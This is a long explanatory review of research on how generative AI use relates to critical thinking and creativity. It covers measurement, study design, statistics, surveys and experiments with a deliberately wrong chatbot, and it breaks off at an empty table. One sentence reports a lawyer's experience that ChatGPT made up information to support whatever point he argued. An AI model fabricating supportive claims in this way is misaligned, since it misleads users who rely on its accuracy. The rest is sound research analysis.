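# How using generative AI affects critical thinking and creativity: the evidence from surveys and experiments

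## What the studies measure and how their designs differ

Generative AI is software that produces new text, code or images on request. In research on its mental effects, the term usually means a chatbot such as ChatGPT, built on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on an enormous body of text to continue whatever the user types. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a national survey, taken less than two years after ChatGPT's public release, in which 39.4% of Americans aged 18 to 64 said they used generative AI. Since 2023, psychologists, education researchers and economists have studied how using it affects people's thinking, originality, work and mental health. Their findings often seem to contradict one another, partly because researchers measure different things under the same name.

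### The basic terms

Scholars have never settled on one definition of critical thinking. The entry *Critical Thinking* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the rival definitions as versions of one idea, "careful thinking directed to a goal". In the best-known attempt at agreement, written up by Facione (1990) for the American Philosophical Association, a panel of 46 experts defined it as "purposeful, self-regulatory judgment" that results in interpretation, analysis, evaluation and inference. Research on AI mostly uses a similar definition, in which critical thinking means analysing, evaluating and combining information to reach a reasoned judgment. John Dewey, who brought the idea into education in 1910, thought that immediately accepting the first answer that comes to mind was the opposite of critical thinking. Much of the worry about chatbots is that people will accept the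 software's answer just as quickly.

People can have a skill without using it. The Center for Assessment (2021) gives the example of someone who can judge whether information is true but does not do so. The supplement *Assessment* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study of almost 8,000 US students whose scores on a skills test and on a questionnaire about thinking habits correlated only weakly. An AI tool could therefore reduce how often people use a skill without changing the skill itself, and a test that tells people to think hard would not detect this.

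Psychologists' standard definition of creativity requires a product to be new and also valuable, or at least suited to its purpose. *Creativity* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2023) links the second condition to Kant's remark that there can be "original nonsense". People and processes are also called creative, but most definitions start from the product, and that choice matters when a chatbot supplies ideas. The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner argues that a creative idea must not be copied, which is why Newton deserves credit for calculus even if Leibniz developed it first. A story whose plot came from ChatGPT may be new and enjoyable, but by Kronfeldner's condition its human author was not creative in devising the plot.

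*Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines cognitive offloading as physical action that reduces the mental demands of a task, such as tilting your head to make out a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder. In research on AI, the term usually means using an outside tool to reduce mental work. Users vary greatly in how much work they give the tool. Having a chatbot write a whole report is automation use, whereas writing the report yourself and asking the chatbot for hints, explanations or comments is augmentation use.

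### Measures of critical thinking

The easiest measure to collect is a questionnaire on which people rate themselves. The Critical Thinking Self-Assessment Scale asks how far they agree that they check whether the reason behind an argument is logically strong. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) cites earlier evidence that people overestimate their abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that respondents can often see which answer scores best, and even honest respondents may not know their own habits. In studies of AI, someone who has read that chatbots make people lazy may also rate themselves accordingly. In Zhi and colleagues' experiment, self-ratings hardly varied between groups whose written work differed substantially.

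Standardized tests of critical thinking have right answers. The Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal presents short passages with multiple-choice questions about which inference follows, what the argument assumes or where its logic fails. The Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment adds short written answers. For example, a test-taker might read about a new medication and have to explain what is wrong with the reasoning. Specialists judge such tests by their reliability (whether they give consistent results) and their validity (whether the scores support the way they are used). A test can be reliable without being valid, just as a bathroom scale can consistently read two kilograms light. Zhi and colleagues object that when a question asks for the flaw, test-takers already know there is one. Someone reading a fluent chatbot answer gets no such warning that it may contain a flaw.

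Some experimenters use a few short puzzles instead. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced the three-item Cognitive Reflection Test to measure whether people resist the first response that comes to mind. In its best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

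The puzzles may not measure reflection. Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, separated two steps in people's answers. They counted any answer other than the tempting wrong one as reflection, whether or not it was correct, and measured calculation as the share of those answers that were correct. Across two studies, the first with 1,413 people, calculation accounted for the test's ability to predict good decisions, and reflection added nothing. People who score lower after using AI could therefore be putting less effort into the arithmetic or doing it less well, while still reading arguments as critically as before. Familiarity can also distort scores, because roughly half of research participants have seen the puzzles before.

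Performance tasks come closer to what the definitions describe. Zhi and colleagues used one in which the participant plays a city council member in a town called Bryn Bower. A company has contaminated the water and offers to address the problem if the city drops its lawsuits and any future claims. The participant receives seven documents, including a map of the contamination, a leaked company estimate of cleanup costs, a campaign group's pamphlet and an irrelevant 90th-birthday interview with the company's founder. The documents support different decisions and vary in reliability. The participant writes an essay that justifies accepting or rejecting the offer.

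Essays earn one point for each valid argument on a fixed list, each reference to a document and each explicit judgment of a source's trustworthiness. They lose a point for each fabrication, writing error or repeated argument. Zhi and colleagues used an LLM to grade the essays and checked its grading by hand on a sample of 100 participants. The human and LLM grades agreed 94.7% of the time on whether a given argument was present. A separate score for one-sidedness is the difference between the number of arguments for and against, so an essay with five against and one for scores 4. An essay with one argument against and none for scores only 1, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that an essay is balanced.

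The larger weakness is that an argument supplied by a chatbot earns the same point as one the participant worked out from the documents. Zhi and colleagues therefore also had participants summarize the documents from memory, rate each source, and judge whether eight statements about the case were right or wrong.

### Measures of creativity

Divergent-thinking tasks ask for many different answers to an open question, such as unusual uses for a brick. Researchers count the answers and the categories they fall into, and check how rare each answer is among all participants' answers. The tasks are quick, but they measure only one part of creativity, because participants don't have to choose the best idea or carry it out. When participants have a chatbot open, the number of answers means very little, because the chatbot can list fifty uses in seconds.

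Other researchers ask judges to rate the originality and usefulness of finished work, such as a story or a product idea, without telling them who had AI help. This fits the standard definition of creativity well, but judges may disagree or reward polish, and averaging several ratings removes only some of the noise.

A judge who reads one story cannot tell that two hundred other writers used the same twist. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to their creator from ideas that are new in history, and the twist could be new to all two hundred writers in the first sense. To detect such sameness, researchers compute how similar the texts are. A language model converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they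 point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little in common. If the average over all pairs is higher among people who used AI than among those who didn't, their work has become more alike, which researchers call homogenization. The score doesn't measure quality, so nonsense texts would count as highly varied, and it can change with the choice of embedding model.

### Four questions about one essay

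If a student writes the Bryn Bower essay with a chatbot open, a grader can judge from the essay whether it is better than it would have been without the chatbot. The grade measures assisted performance, which is the combined performance of the student and the software.

An essay is poor evidence of whether the student was thinking while writing it. Researchers instead use indirect measures, looking at which documents the student opened and what the student remembers afterwards, or recording brain activity.

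To measure unassisted performance, researchers give the student a new set of documents a week later, without the chatbot, and see whether the student does as well alone. Testing whether five years of working with a chatbot would make the student a stronger or weaker reasoner requires repeated tests of the same people over years, along with comparable people who used AI less, but most existing studies last from minutes to weeks.

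An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. A chatbot can raise the grade of an essay that the student submitting it barely read. A student who refuses help may hand in something worse but learn more from writing it. Or the student may get stuck and learn nothing, when a good hint would have let them keep practicing. Headlines about AI making people "smarter" or "dumber" usually leave out which question the researchers asked.

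### What each design can show

A cross-sectional study measures people once. A researcher might ask 500 people how often they use chatbots, give them a critical-thinking test and find that heavier users score lower. The chatbots may have weakened their thinking, but it may also be that people who dislike mental effort took to chatbots sooner, or that younger people both use AI more and score lower for unrelated reasons. Adjusting for age statistically rules out age as the explanation, but not factors the researcher did not measure. A longitudinal study follows the same people over time, so it can at least establish which change came first.

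Research on AI relies heavily on the weaker designs. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers 584 empirical papers, 563 on established technologies such as television and smartphones and 21 on AI. One-time studies with around 100 participants dominated the whole collection, but the papers on established technologies included a much larger share of experiments and long-term studies, while the AI papers relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. The review's database searches ended in August 2025 and targeted only harmful effects, so its counts cannot show whether harm outweighs benefit.

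Randomized experiments assign participants by chance to use a chatbot or to work under a comparison condition. The groups are then similar on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a difference in later scores that is too large to be luck comes from the condition. The result applies only to the conditions tested. An experiment that compares a chatbot with no help does not show how it compares with a search engine, and we can learn little from half an hour with one model about the effects of using its successors for a year. Many experimenters also preregister their work by publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect data, which makes it harder to report only the comparisons that came out well.

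Researchers cannot assign teenagers to ten years with or without AI, but they can sometimes use a natural experiment, in which an outside event exposes some people to a technology and not others. Žnidarič and colleagues cite a study of this general kind by Ackermann and colleagues (2023), which found that wider access to high-speed internet lowered intelligence scores among young adults. With such data, researchers can compare places that got fast connections early with places that got them later. The comparison is sound only if the places would otherwise have developed alike, an assumption researchers can make plausible but cannot prove.

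### Reading an effect size and a correlation

Studies score their outcomes on different scales, so researchers convert differences into a common unit. Take an invented experiment in which the AI group averages 70 points on a test, the comparison group averages 65, and the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores around their average) is 10 in both. The standardized effect size is

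d = (70 − 65) / 10 = 0.5.

If the scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the AI group does better than about 69% of the comparison group. A randomly chosen AI user outscores a randomly chosen non-user about 64% of the time, so the groups overlap heavily. The same five-point difference would give a d of 0.25 if the standard deviation were 20. The value of d doesn't show whether a five-point difference matters in practice.

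Larger samples give more precise effect sizes. With 20 people in each group, a d of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.1 to 1.1, which includes zero effect. With 200 in each group, the interval narrows to about 0.3 to 0.7. In small samples, d also tends to be slightly too high, so many papers report g, which corrects for this. In the example with 20 per group, g is 0.49. A meta-analysis pools such effect sizes from several studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

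A correlation describes how closely two measurements move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If AI use and critical-thinking scores correlate at −0.5, people who are one standard deviation above average in AI use score, on average, half a standard deviation below average in critical thinking. About a quarter of the variation in scores goes along with variation in use (0.5 squared is 0.25). If both measures follow a bell curve, a third of people with above-median AI use would still score above the median in critical thinking. The correlation doesn't show whether AI use affects thinking at all, and it doesn't mean that AI halves anyone's critical thinking or that half of users suffer a loss. A correlation of 0.5 is also a much stronger relation than a d of 0.5, since the usual formula converts it to a d of about 1.15.

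### Expectations from earlier tools

Teachers and parents once worried that pocket calculators would ruin students' arithmetic. An early review of 34 studies, *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, found benefits for computation, especially when students could also use calculators in the test, but very little benefit for understanding concepts. This improvement in assisted performance did not resolve the larger worry about students' arithmetic.

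Hembree and Dessart's 1986 review combined 79 studies. *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000) combined 53, and Ellington's published analysis of 2003 covered 54. According to Margondai and colleagues, the two published analyses found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. The 1986 review also covered unassisted skill, and pupils who had learned with calculators generally did better with pencil and paper too, except in the fourth grade. However, these pupils used calculators alongside ordinary teaching and still practised arithmetic by hand. When a later review favoured calculators, Sir Kevan Collins, then chief executive of England's Education Endowment Foundation, added a similar condition. Schools Week reported that he told teachers to use them "in a considered and thoughtful way", particularly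 with younger students.

Evidence from other tools is patchier. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years. They also discuss the "Google effect", the finding that people remember less when they expect to be able to look something up, but don't rely on it because parts of it have repeatedly failed to replicate. In contrast, a meta-analysis of 57 studies with over 400,000 older adults found that those who used everyday technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. This association is hard to interpret because cognitive decline may also cause people to stop using technology.

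Generative AI may affect thinking differently from earlier tools because of what users can hand over to it. A pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to multiply and why, whereas a chatbot can produce both the argument and the sentences, and adapt to whatever the user asks next. Margondai and colleagues call this a hypothesis with early and methodologically limited support. They also discuss a difference in reliability. People can normally accept a calculator's answer without checking it, but chatbots make mistakes that sound confident, so users still need to judge the output, although careless users can skip that step.

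The evidence on calculators suggests that unassisted skill should hold up where people keep practising and use AI as a supplement. If skill weakens because people hand over composition, the losses should appear in tests taken without AI, mainly among people who had the chatbot do the work for them.

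## Surveys of AI use and critical thinking

Most surveys of AI and critical thinking are cross-sectional, and in them heavier AI users usually rate their own critical thinking lower. When researchers tested people's critical thinking, or asked specifically about checking AI output, they found a weaker or opposite relationship.

### Heavier users rate their own thinking lower

*AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom, recruited through social media. They were far from typical of the population, since nearly half held a doctorate and 22% worked in top management. They answered 23 questions, mostly on six-point scales, about their background, AI use, cognitive offloading and critical thinking. The main question on AI use gave virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms as examples, so "AI" covered more than chatbots. The offloading questions were about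 things like searching Google and using a phone to remember tasks, and did not mention AI.

Gerlich writes that he measured critical thinking partly with a test, the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, but the questionnaire in his appendix contains no test questions. All eight critical-thinking items are self-ratings, such as how often people evaluate their sources and how confident they are of recognizing fake news. The scores therefore reflect how critically people believe they think. *Personality profiles and usage experience are associated with trust and dependence*, a later study that adapted the same eight items, labels the result self-reported critical thinking.

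Gerlich's paper contains two sets of correlations for the same three variables:

| Pair of variables | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| AI use and offloading | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| AI use and critical thinking | −0.49 | −0.68 |
| Offloading and critical thinking | −0.48 | −0.75 |

He doesn't explain the difference, which is large. AI use is associated with about 24% of the variation in critical thinking in the first set and 46% in the second. The first set may use a single question instead of the whole critical-thinking scale, because the text gives −0.494 as the correlation between AI use and evaluating sources.

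The survey found the same pattern by age, with participants aged 17 to 25 reporting more AI use and offloading and rating their critical thinking lower than those aged 46 and over. Gerlich also interviewed 50 of the participants. Younger interviewees described relying heavily on AI, and one felt that "I'm losing my ability to think critically". Some with advanced degrees said they always checked AI output against other sources. Gerlich treats the interviews as support for the survey, but the interviewees were describing the same habits in more detail, and Gerlich did not test whether their thinking had changed.

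The journal, *Societies*, published a correction in September 2025. A table that should have shown results for how often people did mentally demanding activities had duplicated the table for critical-thinking scores. Gerlich (2025), in *Correction*, replaced the table and stated that his conclusions were unaffected. The new table still has the same figures for education and gender as the critical-thinking table, which is very unlikely for two different measures. Those figures also imply that education accounts for more than three quarters of the variation in critical thinking, but the correlation of 0.34 between the two implies about 12%. These problems don't reverse the direction of the associations, but they are a good reason not to rely on the exact coefficients.

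*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey about generative AI in coursework. Between April and June 2025, instructors at five North American universities passed the voluntary survey to their science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) students. The researchers received 392 responses and kept 299 after removing incomplete and careless ones. Students rated their trust in AI, their routine use of it and three thinking habits: reflection (monitoring one's own understanding), need for understanding (wanting to know why a method works) and critical thinking (openness to other views combined with scepticism about claims).

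Choudhuri and colleagues fitted a structural equation model, which combines each group of questions into a score and estimates the relations between the scores at once. Students one standard deviation higher in AI use averaged 0.66 standard deviations lower in reflection, 0.41 lower in critical thinking and 0.21 lower in need for understanding. Students who trusted AI more also used it more (coefficient 0.64). Some of the printed confidence intervals cannot be right, such as the one for need for understanding, which runs from 0.09 to 0.34 although the estimate is negative.

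Choudhuri and colleagues unexpectedly found that students who enjoyed technology, tolerated risk and felt confident with computers used AI more and, through that use, reported weaker thinking habits. These relationships looked similar for newer and more advanced students, and for those with more and less AI experience.

### Confidence and checking at work

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research surveyed 319 knowledge workers about particular tasks instead of general habits. They recruited the workers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All the workers used generative AI at work at least weekly, and 72% were under 35. Each described three tasks they had done with AI, which gave 936 usable examples. For each task, they reported whether they had thought critically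 and rated their confidence in the AI, in their own ability to do the task without it, and in their ability to evaluate its output. They reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples.

Workers were less likely to report critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more likely to when they had more confidence in themselves. Lee and colleagues estimated these relationships with logistic regression, in which coefficients are changes in the logarithm of the odds. The coefficient for confidence in the AI was −0.69, so each extra point on the five-point scale roughly halved the odds that a worker reported critical thinking (e to the power −0.69 is 0.50). For a worker with a 60% chance of reporting it (odds of 1.5 to 1), one more point of confidence in the AI lowers the chance to 43% (odds of 0.75 to 1). One more point of self-confidence, which had a coefficient of 0.26,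 raises it to 66%. Confidence in evaluating the output had a coefficient of 0.31, similar to that for self-confidence.

The workers' free-text answers suggest why. Of the 319 workers, 83 gave trust in or reliance on the AI as a reason for not thinking critically, and 58 said they had difficulty checking its answers, for example because they didn't know the subject. Someone who can do the task without AI is better able to notice a mistake. Choudhuri and colleagues' result for confident students doesn't conflict with this, because they asked about students' confidence in using computers, not in doing the work itself.

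Task difficulty could also explain the pattern. A worker who asks ChatGPT to correct the spelling in an email has good reason to be confident in it and little reason to think hard about the result. Lee and colleagues' model accounted for whether people wanted to create something, find information or get advice, but not for how hard the task was or how serious an error would be. Some of the critical thinking that people skipped may therefore have been unnecessary. Lee and colleagues state that their analysis does not establish causation.

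Lee and colleagues also asked workers to compare the effort that six kinds of mental work took with and without AI. Workers reported less effort with AI in most examples, ranging from 55% of examples for evaluation to 79% for comprehension. In their comments, they described the remaining effort as shifting from doing tasks towards checking and directing the AI, which the researchers call "stewardship". A lawyer could find relevant laws quickly but had to verify them, because ChatGPT made up information to support whatever point he was making. A nurse used ChatGPT to write a pamphlet for diabetic patients and compared the text with her hospital's guidelines. Another participant found that fitting generated code to existing code took more effort than writing it would have.

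Workers reported more effort for evaluation in only 16% of the examples, so checking became a larger share of the work mainly because the rest took less effort. They were comparing their current work with a remembered or imagined version without AI, and Lee and colleagues noticed that some workers confused an easier task with easier critical thinking. Since everyone in the sample used AI, the study cannot show whether users think less critically than non-users.

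### Surveys that used reasoning tests

Few surveys tested their participants' critical thinking. An Indonesian study, *Pengaruh Ketergantungan AI Generatif terhadap Kemampuan Berpikir Kritis Mahasiswa*, gave 362 university students a 16-item critical-thinking test and a questionnaire about dependency on generative AI. More dependent students scored lower, even after adjustment for gender, age and frequency of use. But dependency and these other factors together accounted for only 5.3% of the variation in scores. Even if dependency accounted for all of it, its correlation with scores would be about −0.23, much weaker than the correlations Gerlich found with self-ratings. Part of the difference may come from how people rate themselves, although the two studies also had different participants and asked different questions about AI.

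Bari, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 22 people, mostly students, and gave them seven short puzzles, including the bat-and-ball problem. The average score was 68%. People who agreed more strongly that AI had reduced their patience for struggling with problems tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.36. With only 22 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.68 to 0.07, so the true correlation could be zero. Most of the puzzles also require arithmetic, a weakness they share with the Cognitive Reflection Test.

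Bari and colleagues also used a computer program to sort participants into groups with similar answers. It produced three:

- Over-reliant users felt uncomfortable without AI, had less patience and scored lowest on average.
- Mixed-strategy users scored highest on average but varied most.
- Balanced support-seekers seemed to turn to AI after making some effort themselves.

The groups averaged about seven people, so replacing a few participants could have changed the result. Grouping people by how they use AI is still useful, because a measure of how often they use it gives the same score to someone who asks for hints and someone who copies answers.

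The association between AI use and critical thinking can reverse depending on the questions a survey asks. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) introduced a scale for how carefully people think about AI output, and people with higher scores tended to use AI more often. Regular users may learn where chatbots go wrong, careful people may feel safer using them, or regular users may have more occasions of checking to remember. Someone could become better at checking chatbots while getting worse at building an argument alone, so this result and Gerlich's could both be correct.

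### What a mediation analysis calculates

Gerlich, like Choudhuri and colleagues, tested a proposed causal chain as well as correlations. In Gerlich's chain, AI use increases offloading, which then reduces critical thinking. Offloading, the middle variable, is called the mediator. Mediation analysis estimates how much of the association between AI use and critical thinking it accounts for.

Gerlich estimated the total relation between AI use and critical thinking at −0.42. The "indirect effect" is the product of two other estimates, how strongly AI use predicts offloading and how strongly offloading predicts critical thinking among people with the same level of AI use. This product was −0.25, and the remaining −0.17 is the "direct effect". Offloading therefore statistically accounted for about 60% of the association.

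The word "effect" suggests a cause, but the calculation contains no information about what came first. We can see this by running it in both directions on the second set of correlations in Gerlich's paper. In his order, from AI use through offloading to critical thinking, the figures are:

a = 0.72

b = (−0.75 − (0.72 × −0.68)) / (1 − 0.72²) = −0.54

a × b = −0.39

This is 57% of the total of −0.68, close to the share Gerlich reported. Now suppose that people who think less critically do more offloading, and that the habit of offloading leads them to AI tools. The chain then runs from critical thinking through offloading to AI use:

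a = −0.75

b = (0.72 − (−0.75 × −0.68)) / (1 − 0.75²) = 0.48

a × b = −0.36

The reversed chain accounts for 53% of the same total. Both models reproduce the three correlations exactly, so the data cannot show which is right. Something else, such as a dislike of mental effort, could instead cause all three correlations.

To establish Gerlich's chain, researchers would have to show that AI use changes how much people offload, and that offloading changes how they think. Measuring the same people repeatedly would help show which change came first but would not rule out other causes. Randomly assigning people to use AI would show whether it increases offloading. However, participants would still choose how much to offload, and those who offloaded more might already differ in how they think. Researchers would therefore have to vary offloading too, for instance by having some participants attempt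 the problem before using AI.

Choudhuri and colleagues claim "full mediation", meaning that trust in AI weakens thinking habits only by increasing use. Their own figures fit this poorly. After removing measurement noise and ignoring whether the relation is positive or negative, they estimate a correlation of about 0.73 between trust and use, and 0.81 between use and reflection. If trust were related to reflection only through use, the correlation between trust and reflection should be about 0.73 × 0.81, or 0.59, but they estimate it at 0.84. Students' answers about trust and reflection must therefore also be connected in some other way.

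Choudhuri and colleagues say in their limitations section that they report associations, not causation, but elsewhere they describe how AI use "affected" students. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, are more careful, describing their survey as a snapshot that does not show what caused what or in what order. Yan, Fang and Zou (2026), in *The association between generative AI use and university students’ critical thinking*, also used a survey taken at one time, testing another mediation model on self-reports from 421 Chinese undergraduates.

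### Reverse causation, age and education

The chain could realistically run in reverse. A student who has lost interest in a course, or has fallen too far behind to follow it, may stop reflecting on the material and then start giving the assignments to a chatbot. In a survey at the end of term, this student would look the same as one whose habits weakened because of the chatbot. Answers from the start of the course, before either student used AI much, would help tell them apart.

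Another problem is confounding, in which a third factor influences both AI use and critical thinking. Age is an obvious candidate. In an invented survey, four people in their twenties and four in their fifties report their weekly AI use and take a reasoning test. Each row of the table shows two people.

| Age group | AI use per week | Test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Twenties | 6 hours | 50 and 60 |
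| Twenties | 10 hours | 50 and 60 |
| Fifties | 2 hours | 70 and 80 |
| Fifties | 6 hours | 70 and 80 |

Within each age group, AI use makes no difference, so the correlation is zero. The younger people average 55 whether they use AI for 6 hours or 10, and the older people average 75 whether they use it for 2 hours or 6.

Scores fall as AI use rises entirely because the younger people use AI more and score lower for some other reason. A researcher who ignores age sees an average score of 75 among people who use AI for 2 hours, 65 among those who use it for 6 and 55 among those who use it for 10. The correlation across all eight people is −0.63, and each extra hour appears to lower the score by 2.5 points. But persuading a 25-year-old to cut back from 10 hours to 6 would not raise their score at all.

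Gerlich's data could have the same problem, since his younger participants both used AI more and rated their thinking lower. He writes that the association remained after he controlled for demographic variables, but the table for that analysis includes education and not age. He also does not mention adjusting for age in the mediation analysis. Without correlations for age, readers cannot work out how much of the association would remain after adjusting for it.

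In Gerlich's first set of correlations, education explains little of the association between AI use and critical thinking, at least when measured as a simple ranking of qualifications. Education correlates at −0.34 with AI use and 0.34 with critical thinking, and adjusting for it reduces the correlation between AI use and critical thinking only from −0.49 to −0.42. But people with the same degree can still differ in curiosity, workload or how well they reasoned before they used AI, and Gerlich did not measure these differences directly.

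### Related questions answered by the same person

When people answer every survey question in a single sitting, their self-image can influence several answers at once. Someone proud of being a careful thinker may report both using AI sparingly and always checking sources. Such answers can produce a negative correlation between reported AI use and reported critical thinking, even if AI has not changed anyone's reasoning ability.

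Overlapping questions in Gerlich's questionnaire make this worse. In the section on AI use, Gerlich asks whether people cross-check AI information with other sources. A critical-thinking item is nearly the same, asking whether they compare several sources before forming an opinion based on AI recommendations. Four of the eight critical-thinking items are about AI, so people who never use it can't sensibly answer them. The offloading section includes a question about how likely people are to search online instead of working out an answer themselves, which resembles the question about using AI to find information or solve problems. Given this overlap, the strong correlation between AI use and offloading is unsurprising.

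Choudhuri and colleagues checked for bias from using one questionnaire and concluded that it was not a concern, because a single common factor explained 26.6% of the variation in answers, below the usual cutoff of 50%. The check would catch a bias that dominated the whole questionnaire, but it could miss one that affected only the answers about AI and reflection. A better safeguard is to use different sources, such as software logs for AI use and a test for critical thinking, so that a person's self-image doesn't shape both measurements. Researchers would still have to deal with reverse causation and confounding.

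### What students believe and what surveys can establish

Schwartz and Diliberti (*More Students Use AI for Homework*, 2026) asked students whether AI harms thinking, using the American Youth Panel of the RAND Corporation, a US research organization. The data were nationally representative and covered students from middle school to college (eSchool News, *Student use of AI for homework rises*, 2026). The share using AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December. The share who agreed that using AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking rose from 54% in February to 67% in December (*Students Think AI Hurts Their Thinking. They Use It Anyway*, 2026).

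Schwartz told Education Week (2026) that believing AI harms your critical thinking does not prove that it does. Students may be reporting what they have noticed in themselves or their classmates, or repeating what teachers and newspapers have told them. The California School Boards Association's *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework* reports that 78% of students who didn't use AI thought it harmed critical thinking, compared with 60% of those who did. Students who expect harm may avoid AI, and those who use it may prefer to think it harmless. Some users may also have concluded from experience that the danger is smaller than they had heard.

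The RAND results are still good evidence of what American students believe and how quickly their beliefs are changing. Surveys are well suited to finding out how many people use AI and what they use it for, provided the sample represents the population. The samples used by Gerlich and by Lee and colleagues do not, so their averages can't be applied to all British adults or all office workers.

Surveys can also find reasons and circumstances that an experimenter might not think of. In Lee and colleagues' study, a sales representative said he had no time to think over AI output because he had to meet a daily quota or risk losing his job. Another worker left the checking of marketing text to the colleagues responsible for it. Neither situation arises for a laboratory participant who has half an hour to write one essay.

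The associations are most useful as hypotheses for experiments. An experiment could give everyone the same task and tell a randomly chosen half of the participants how often a chatbot gets it wrong. If confidence in AI makes people check less, the warned participants should check more. If confidence and less checking go together only because easy tasks need little checking, the warning should make little difference.

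## Experiments on reasoning with an AI at hand

In Lee and colleagues' survey, workers who had more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, but the survey didn't show how often they had accepted a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, addressed this by secretly controlling whether the chatbot was right. Other experimenters have varied when people could open a chatbot, compared it with web search, or combined it with training in reasoning. They mostly measured how well participants performed with assistance, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean that a participant reasoned better.

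### A chatbot that is secretly wrong

Shaw and Nave used seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, each with a tempting wrong answer. The page for each puzzle included a chat window running GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Participants could ask it anything or ignore it, and they typed in the final answer themselves. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the model give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short, confident explanation.

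The first of three preregistered experiments tested 359 people in a university laboratory. The 121 who worked alone answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. The 238 who had the chatbot answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Correct advice therefore raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by about 14 (Shaw and Nave's abstract rounds this to 15).

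These averages understate how much the advice affected participants who asked for it, because they opened the chat on only slightly more than half of the puzzles. If the chat had no effect when left unopened, correct advice raised accuracy by about 46 points on the puzzles where participants opened it (25.2 divided by 0.544), and wrong advice lowered it by about 27 points (14.3 divided by 0.528).

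Participants who opened the chat followed its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. The second figure overstates the harm the chatbot did, since many people make the tempting mistake without any help. By the calculation above, roughly 27 of every 100 consultations of the faulty chatbot would have ended in a correct answer without it. In most of the others, the participant would probably have been wrong anyway.

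### What "cognitive surrender" means

Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, which they define as "adopting AI outputs with minimal scrutiny". They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about the result. Asking a chatbot for possible approaches and choosing among them would be offloading, whereas typing in its answer without considering whether it makes sense would be surrender.

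The distinction is part of a larger theory. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Shaw and Nave add AI as a System 3, located outside the brain, which can support the other two or replace them. Their experiments don't test whether AI should count as a third system. A classmate's advice would also raise scores when it was correct and lower them when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave did not include a human adviser or a printed answer sheet for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the effect is specific to AI.

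They also had to infer surrender from the final answers. Pooling the three experiments, they looked at every puzzle on which a participant consulted a faulty chatbot, and counted following its wrong answer as surrender (73.2% of cases) and rejecting it for the correct one as offloading (19.7%). In the remaining 7.1%, participants rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one. Participants would count as having surrendered even if they had worked through the explanation carefully and found it convincing, or had already settled on the same wrong answer and asked the chatbot to confirm it. The 73.2% is therefore the rate at which people ended up with the chatbot's mistake, not necessarily the rate at which they stopped thinking.

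In the first experiment, participants who trusted AI more opened the chat more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Those who scored higher on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) were less likely to follow them. Shaw and Nave measured these traits instead of assigning them, so the traits may not have caused the differences. The result for trust fits Lee and colleagues' survey, but is based on observed errors instead of self-reports.

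### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave a randomly chosen group 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest unlimited time. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one randomly placed puzzle, which tested how well they did alone. On that puzzle, the time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%.

People with a time limit did not rely more on the chatbot than people without one, contrary to what Shaw and Nave expected. They opened it on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% for people without a limit, and followed its wrong answers about equally often (72.3% and 74.6%). Correct answers from the chatbot did offset the effect of the time limit. Among people who opened the chat at least twice, those with a limit solved 71.3% of puzzles when the chatbot was right, far more than people with unlimited time solved alone, but only 12.1% when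 it was wrong.

The third experiment tested whether money and feedback would make people check the chatbot's answers more carefully. Among 450 online participants, a randomly chosen group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they weren't simply more suspicious of everything it said. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

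| Percentage of puzzles answered correctly | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
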